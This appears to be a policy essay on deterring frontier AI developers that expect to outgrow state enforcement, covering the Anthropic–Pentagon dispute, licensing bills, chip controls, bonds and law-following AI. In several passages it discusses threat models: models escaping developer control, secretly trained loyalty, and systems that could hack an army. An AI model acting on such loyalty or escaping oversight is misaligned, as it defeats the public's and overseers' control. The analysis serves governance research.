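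Anthropic could hardly have avoided the order by following the rules, because it had not failed to meet any published standard. It said that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, and that other capable models, including rivals', could find the same vulnerability and write an attack for it. The order's removal did depend on conduct, since it came after the new safeguards and weeks of negotiation. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* also reports that the government required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. Developers therefore had reason to show officials their models early, but they still had to guess what would satisfy the officials.

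The order is weak evidence about whether the government could control a later, stronger Anthropic. Suppose that in May a rival developer thought there was a 60% chance that the government would still be able to enforce the law after takeoff. If it believed that a government that would lose control was just as likely to issue such an order as one that would keep it, the order in June should not have changed that estimate. If it believed that a government that would keep control was one and a half times as likely to issue the order, its estimate should have risen to 69%, and its q should have fallen from 0.4 to 0.31. Nobody knows the right ratio, but it is probably close to one, since getting a product turned off in 2026 takes only a written order and a company that fears the legal consequences of defying it, and controlling a company after takeoff would require much more.

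### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over contract terms, when Anthropic refused to supply a version of Claude without safeguards against its use in mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of endangering national security and labelled it a supply-chain risk. The government made the designations formal in March under two separate laws, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The label lets the government stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products on government work.

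Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It won in California in August. Judge Rita Lin found "unlawful retaliation" for the company's public criticism (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She wrote that officials had wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

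The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition of a risk turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might change Claude to refuse military tasks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not allow the government to blacklist a contractor for openly enforcing its restrictions.

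On 13 October Anthropic asked the whole court to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

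The designation signalled will because the Pentagon made a large sacrifice, giving up a leading supplier just before a war with Iran. However, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the Pentagon kept using ClaudeGov, the version of the model for government customers, after the designation. The harm to Anthropic was modest. The ruling leaves the rest of the federal government free to buy from the company, whose revenue kept growing fast in the following month. The government showed that it was willing to punish Anthropic, but a penalty aimed at government contracts has not made the company drop its restrictions.

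The designation did depend on conduct, but the conduct was a refusal to remove safeguards. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports the company's warning that American firms now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A developer that learned from this episode would try harder to avoid offending the defence secretary and might take less care over how armies use its models. The government can answer that elected officials, rather than a company, should decide what the armed forces do with a tool they have bought. That is a reasonable position on who should decide, but it doesn't make the designation a deterrent against recklessness.

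The case is slightly relevant to the state's reach after takeoff. The majority accepted that Anthropic could influence Claude because it had trained the model and might in theory push updates to it. This resembles the worry that an army could come to depend on systems loyal to their maker. An army that can remove one supplier's models, and has practised doing so, is harder for a supplier to coerce later, but only if another supplier's models are nearly as good.

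Independent courts complicate the government's signal. A judge who strikes down an order makes the executive look weaker, and a developer may conclude that it can fight any order for years. But judges who require evidence of wrongdoing also make punishment depend more on conduct, and a penalty influences companies only if their conduct affects whether they receive it. Companies might therefore reasonably obey the law more when courts can overrule the government, even if they fear the government less.

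### China's treatment of Ant and Alibaba

The Chinese government faced no comparable obstacle when it confronted Ant Group, the finance affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. In October 2020 Ant was about to raise at least $34 billion in the largest share offering in history. On 24 October Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, gave a speech accusing financial regulators of stifling innovation. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the offering the next day, two days before trading was due to begin.

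In April 2021 China's competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform. Regulators also made Ant Group reorganise as a financial holding company supervised by the central bank, and in January 2023 Jack Ma gave up control of Ant. Alibaba's shares lost more than half their value between October 2020 and the end of 2021, though other new rules for technology companies and slower growth also contributed.

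After that, no developer in China can have much doubt that the state is willing and able to act against a company. Ant was also deeply embedded in daily life, with about a billion users of its payment app, Alipay. Officials left the app running while they changed who controlled the company and how it lent money. A state can thus discipline a company it depends on if it can separate the service from the people who run it. That would be harder with an AI developer that alone could update and inspect its systems.

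It is less clear what the government was punishing. The fine was for a specific practice that broke competition law, and a company could avoid such a fine by changing its contracts. Ant's lending, which relied heavily on banks' money, had worried regulators for years. But the suspension came ten days after the speech, and many business people concluded that the government was punishing criticism. A founder who believes this will keep quiet in public, but may not make his products any safer.

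Ant also had much less power than a developer would have in the imagined takeoff. Partner banks and investors supplied almost all the money it lent to consumers, and the state owned many of those banks. AI companies depend in a similar way on chips and electricity, so the example is relevant to them today, but it is not evidence about a company whose systems could get around such controls on their own. The British state's eventual takeover of the East India Company is better evidence there because that company had an army, though the case is much older.

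### Washington's promise not to "stifle" AI

In the same weeks as the D.C. Circuit's ruling, President Trump sent developers the opposite message. He said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News), and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press). That day he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to Associated Press. NDTV Profit describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, and quotes Trump calling it "morally binding".

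The accord is a weak signal on both sides of Fearon's distinction between sinking costs and tying hands. The government gave up almost nothing to sign it and did not commit itself to penalizing a company that breaks its word. A breach would embarrass the president and might provoke him to retaliate, but a developer cannot tell from the text whether he would. The accord might still be useful, because the auditors, if competent, could supply evidence that officials later use in court.

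A promise to hold back is as easy to make as a threat, and the same administration had shut down a model in June without warning. Developers probably give more weight to officials' actions than to the president's words. Together, these suggest a government that is willing to act against a company but has no settled idea of when it should. In the formula, that raises the chance of a sanction for companies that comply as well as for those that don't, which weakens the reason to comply.

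Trump's refusal is not direct evidence about the state's power, since a government may be able to regulate and choose not to. But the choice affects that power over time. If a fast takeoff is possible, a government that does not slow research makes it more likely that a company will become powerful before any court has ruled on its conduct. A developer could therefore treat the vow as a reason to raise q, as well as to lower its estimate of the chance of being prosecuted next year. An ordinary repeal, by contrast, changes the rules without reducing the state's power.

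### Nationalisation

A state that doubts it can control a developer later could take over the developer first. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that no startup could handle superintelligence, and predicted that the American government would run some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the arrangement to be closer to the Pentagon's relationship with its large contractors than to outright seizure. Anthropic has told its investors that it considers nationalisation a possible risk.

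Merging the leading companies into one state-owned project would be, in Powell's terms, preventive action by a declining side. It would do more than any fine to settle doubts about the state's reach after takeoff, because the state would own the computers and employ the researchers. But it might only move the problem, because Katzke and Futerman's warning applies to a project director or a president as much as to a chief executive. Officials would also have no second developer whose models they could use to check the first.

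Nationalisation is a poor punishment. The American constitution requires the government to pay owners for property it takes, so shareholders of a company worth $1.5 trillion would receive roughly that sum, about a fifth of annual federal spending, and might welcome it. Managers would lose control of the company, and a founder who expected to shape the future might fear that more than any fine. But the threat would influence the founder's conduct only if the government seized companies that broke rules and left the others alone, whereas Aschenbrenner's argument would apply to the leading developer however well it behaved.

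American law also limits how suddenly a president can act. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he could not do so without authority from Congress, and he gave the mills back. The owners had a remedy because the president obeyed the court. A threat to nationalise an AI developer would therefore be much more believable if Congress had already passed a law permitting it and setting out the conditions.

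The conditions under which the law allowed a takeover would affect what developers hide. If the first company to automate its research could be taken over, every company would have a reason to conceal that step, and officials would have a reason to seize companies on suspicion. If the law allowed a takeover only of a company that refused inspection or lied about its progress, an honest developer could avoid it. A developer that expected takeoff within months might still gamble on not being caught, so officials would need some way to detect the lie while they could still act on it.

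## Measures that do not depend on punishing a developer later

A developer that expects to be beyond the reach of any court by 2030 may have a high loss-of-enforcement probability, q, for a fine due in four years, but q is close to zero for an order that takes effect within weeks. A government can therefore act before takeoff. It can also try to lower q by securing the means to enforce its decisions after takeoff, or threaten a larger sanction.

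Larger sanctions have the least effect on a developer that already discounts the future. With q at 0.9 and a 50% chance of conviction, a $5 billion fine has an expected cost of $250 million. Doubling the fine raises that to $500 million, and so does lowering q to 0.8. If q starts at 0.1, lowering it to zero raises the expected cost by only 11%. A small improvement in the state's future reach therefore has the largest proportional effect on the developers that least expect to be punished.

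### Licences and tests before training or internal use

A licensing rule requires a developer to get permission before it acts. To restrain a company in a race, the rule has to cover training or internal use as well as sales.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for such rules that were circulating in Congress in early December 2026. Under all three, a new regulator in the Department of Commerce would set up tests, and the government could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a release. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft from three members of the House, would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well. It would also let CAISI, the government's testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues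 think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

The limit on growth matters more here than the tests, which check whether the model itself is dangerous. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, the third proposal, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident (Rep. Trahan's office's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft with similar thresholds, under which the government could halt a model only over biological weapons, cyberattacks or escape from its developer's control. A model that obeyed its developer perfectly might pass every such test even while the company built a decisive lead.

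A licence also needs enforcement that works immediately. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to shut down a system and fine it up to $20 million a day for refusing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Anthropic's sales in October ran at about $220 million a day. At the maximum fine, six months of refusal would cost about $3.7 billion, well below the $10 billion that a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning was worth in the earlier examples. The order would stop a determined developer only because officials could also enter the building or cut off the power. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

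The strongest objection to these bills is that they may take effect too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if it were signed in January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028. A developer that sees a 30% chance of takeoff each year would put the chance of takeoff during those 18 months at 41%. Passage is also doubtful. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto would take 67 there and 290 in the House. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. Overriding a veto by President Trump would therefore take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

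Supporters can reply that the emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once, and a developer in a hurry has most reason to fear that power. Something like licensing also exists already. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration now does. However, MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the administration's executive order of 2 June is voluntary and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Informal pressure works quickly, but a developer on good terms with the president may expect to escape it.

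A deadline for the regulator would protect companies from endless delay. MeriTalk describes a bill that would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed the deadline, the company could go ahead. But if a fast takeoff brought several models a month, an agency short of staff would lose its veto over those it couldn't review in time.

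### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator inside a company can see how it uses models it has not made public. This makes officials more likely to notice a breach, lets them act sooner, and makes it harder for a developer to hide that it has automated its research. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, and the White House's new Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

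Independent testing is difficult to arrange. Ramakrishnan points out that the organisations testing models today depend on the companies' goodwill for access, so they have reason not to offend them. Former employees of the leading developers founded many of these organisations, and some may still own shares in the companies they examine. Evaluators may also have no power to act on what they find. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026)).

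A statute could address much of this by giving evaluators a right of entry, paying them from a public fund and requiring them to report. Anthropic's draft would require registered evaluators to report an imminent danger to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. That seems prompt at the recent pace of AI progress, but if AI were progressing nine times as fast, those three days would bring as much progress as roughly four weeks at the recent pace.

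Evaluators may not understand the models they examine. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee, and that it is getting harder to know why they do what they do. But evaluators can report some of the most useful facts without understanding a model, such as that the company has begun a training run, moved half its chips to research or stopped asking people to approve changes. Rep. Whitesides's office describes a bill that would have CAISI monitor how AI systems develop their successors, and that monitoring would depend on much the same information.

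### Chips and data centres

Control over computing power can restrain a developer before takeoff and may also lower q, because it affects what the state can physically do later. If a developer's q is 0.9 mainly because it believes it could defy a court and keep its data centres running, a reliable way to switch them off might lower q to 0.6. The expected cost of the $5 billion fine would then rise from $250 million to $1 billion.

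American chip controls in late 2026 mostly target other countries. A recent rule covers leasing chips to Chinese customers, and members of both parties want to add tighter export limits to the annual defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. These rules do little to restrain a company in California. They may even improve its chances of a decisive lead by slowing its Chinese rivals, though a longer national lead would also let the US government slow its own developers with less fear of China overtaking them.

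The same tools could work at home. Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced chips, now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, and officials could use a domestic register of chip locations to identify which buildings to disconnect. Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan for federal charters, which is not yet a bill, would bar companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)). Every developer would then rent its computers from a company that has less to gain from the developer's victory and ordinary reasons to obey a judge.

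A switch that stops a company's computers is useless if the government depends too heavily on the company to risk using it. The risk would be smaller if the government could stop only the computers used for research and leave those that serve customers running, so the law would have to make companies keep the two separate. Officials may also be lax for other reasons. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Department of Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, including 225,000 for two companies that are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, though none had shipped by then.

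### Money paid in advance

A bond is a deposit that a developer loses if it breaks the rules. Because the company has already handed over the money, a bond removes the problem of collecting from a bankrupt company, but it only partly solves the problem of collecting from a powerful one. If takeoff makes the state powerless, the developer may take the deposit back or no longer care about it. Either way, the result is the same whether or not the company obeyed, so the possibility of such a future gives it no additional reason to obey.

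How much a bond deters depends on how soon the developer can get it back. Suppose a developer sees a 44% chance each year that the state loses its power to enforce. The developer would then put q, the chance that the state cannot enforce a fine due in four years, at about 0.9. The example also assumes a 50% chance of proving a breach and ignores interest.

| Sanction of $5 billion | q when it is decided | Expected cost of a breach |
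|---|---|---|
| Fine after four years | 0.9 | $250 million |
| Bond, returned after one year if the company has complied | 0.44 | $1.4 billion |
| Bond, returned after three months if the company has complied | 0.13 | $2.2 billion |

The one-year bond deters more than five times as strongly as the fine of the same size. Deterring a shortcut worth $10 billion would take a one-year bond of about $36 billion, roughly a quarter of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments. Anthropic could afford that, but a smaller rival might not, and bonds of this size would push some competitors out. A bond also works better if the developer has to prove that it complied, because the developer then has to wait longer for its money if it delays.

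An escrow account, in which a neutral party holds the deposit, protects the developer against a government that might keep the money unfairly. Compulsory insurance also costs the developer money in advance, and a good insurer may require precautions. But an insurer bases its premium on what it expects to pay, and it expects to pay nothing if no court survives to enforce a claim. The premium therefore leaves out the worst outcomes. The government fee that Trout proposed for each large training run would include them. Hashim and colleagues mention no bond or compulsory insurance in their account of the three proposals in Congress. They do say that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models harm outsiders by acting in unintended ways, but this liability would apply only after the harm.

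### Managers and staff who gain little from winning

A company may gain a trillion dollars by winning a race, but most of the people who would have to break the law for it would gain far less. Suppose that a shortcut adds one percentage point to the chance of winning $1 trillion, and that anyone who helps has a 50% chance of conviction if courts survive. If courts have a 10% chance of surviving, the chance of prison is 5%. A founder who owns 2% of the company gains an average of $200 million from the shortcut, so the threat deters him only if prison would be at least as bad for him as losing $4 billion. A researcher whose shares would be worth $2 million if the company won gains an average of $20,000, so the threat deters her if prison would be at least as bad as losing $400,000, which it probably would be for most people.

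Personal penalties can restrain employees even where a company would ignore a fine. They work best if the offence is complete before takeoff. Under Jayapal's plan, executives would certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that their company is safe and complies with the law, so prosecutors could bring charges over a false statement within months. Ramakrishnan suggests holding officers and directors personally liable if their company skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used and a catastrophe followed. That would give them a reason to copy other developers' best practices, but the penalty would come only after the catastrophe.

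Employees can also warn the public. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also cover reports that a company has failed to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to fast-track it in September, but it was still pending in November (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026).

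A researcher who expects takeoff soon might discount whistleblower protection as heavily as her employer discounts a fine, because a lawsuit over her dismissal could take years. A public fund that replaced her lost shares within weeks would reassure her more than a right to sue. Her warning takes effect as soon as she gives it, and no later victory by the company can undo it. The larger weakness is that a company that has replaced its researchers with AI has few people left who could refuse an order or report one.

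### Selling every model that the company uses

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra considers keeping several companies level with one another so that none could dominate. She thinks this would be hard to arrange, and that a tighter race would leave each company less time to make its systems safe. She prefers requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. A government or a rival could then use the leader's best model to find flaws in its own networks, design defences and check the leader's claims.

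Some models, such as Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber, may be too dangerous to sell freely, and Cotra's rule alone would put them in the hands of criminals. The rule could be combined with a licence, so that a company could not use a model internally until it was safe enough to sell. This would slow the leading developer considerably. A weaker version would let companies use a dangerous model if they also supplied it to government agencies and approved defenders.

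A rule requiring developers to sell access to their models might achieve little without detailed terms. A developer could charge a prohibitive price, or claim that it had no spare chips while running a million copies itself. Even a short delay before sale could leave customers far behind during a takeoff. The rule would therefore need a deadline, a price limit and a minimum share of computing power for outside customers, and someone to check all three. These terms would not prevent a developer from secretly training the model to be loyal to it.

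### AI that obeys the law

Cotra's other proposal addresses secret loyalty. Companies would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and keep internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them otherwise. Cullen O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and other colleagues have developed a similar idea called "law-following AI". In their view, an AI agent should refuse to break certain basic laws, such as criminal and constitutional law, even if its owner orders it to. AI systems could have a legal duty to refuse without having legal rights.

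An old obstacle to a coup is that the people needed to carry it out might refuse. If AI systems could be made to refuse illegal orders, they would restore this obstacle. A developer whose own systems would not hack the army or hide evidence from a court would find it much harder to become more powerful than the state, even if its managers wanted that. Amodei similarly suggests that autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders and legislation. A court or legal panel might hold an off switch, or the systems might learn to seek out legitimate authority themselves.

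Checking is again the weak point, because tests might miss a hidden loyalty. An inspector who watched the training would have a better chance of finding it than one who could only question the finished model. Even a law-following system would help a company outgrow the state by lawful means. Laws also conflict between countries, and lawyers disagree about what they mean. Such conflicts and disagreements are a smaller problem for the core of criminal law, since nobody seriously disputes that disabling an army's weapons is a crime. Congress could also make it a specific offence to train a secret loyalty into a model, so that a law-following system would refuse to help with the training.

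Ramakrishnan applies the idea to ordinary lawsuits. If an AI system did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, a court could treat this as a malfunction and let the jury find the developer negligent without further proof. That would help victims who cannot find an expert willing to testify against the industry. It would improve their chances of winning, but not the chance that a court could still enforce the judgment.

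### How the measures compare when q is high

| Effect | Measures | If the developer puts q near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Act before takeoff | Licences and tests, limits on growth, evaluators, short-term bonds, quarterly certification, whistleblowing | Still effective, provided that they start in time |
| Lower q | Control of chips and data centres, sale of internal models, law-following AI | Can restrain the developer even if it doubts them |
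| Only raise the sanction or the chance of conviction | Larger fines, bonds held for many years, directors' liability after a catastrophe, the malfunction rule | Almost no effect |

Some measures belong in two rows. For example, evaluators can also lower q if what they learn helps officials keep up. Unlike a costly signal of resolve, measures that lower q don't have to persuade anyone. A developer that wrongly thinks it could defeat an off switch may take more risks than it should, but the switch will still work.

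### The risk of giving the state too much power

The power to license, inspect and switch off every leading developer would be dangerous in the wrong hands. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company's talks with the Pentagon failed in early 2026, The Hill reported. Under a licensing law, the same officials could have threatened to close the company instead. Supervision can also give an agency early access to tools it wants for itself. The National Security Agency, which would review models under one of the bills, both hacks foreign networks and defends American ones.

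The design of the controls could matter as much as their strength. As an invented example, suppose that strict control cuts the chance of a company outgrowing the state from 10% to 2%, but raises the chance that officials use AI to entrench themselves from 3% to 8%. The total falls only from 13% to 10%. If courts and Congress kept the second danger at 4%, the total would fall to 6%.

Anthropic's draft bill tries to limit government power by letting only the Department of Commerce act to halt a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. All other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that this arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The main obstacles are probably the high thresholds and the ban on action by anyone else, rather than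 the need for a judge, since courts can issue emergency orders within a day or two. A law could lower the thresholds and still require a judge's order.

Other checks would apply to the government's own use of AI. The Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, another of Schiff's bills, would limit the military's use of AI in lethal strikes, according to UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI*. Amodei favors banning fully autonomous weapons within the country and giving anyone facing government action access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Law-following AI systems could refuse illegal orders from officials, which may be their greatest advantage over an off switch that a president controls. But they would offer little protection against a government that could rewrite the law first.
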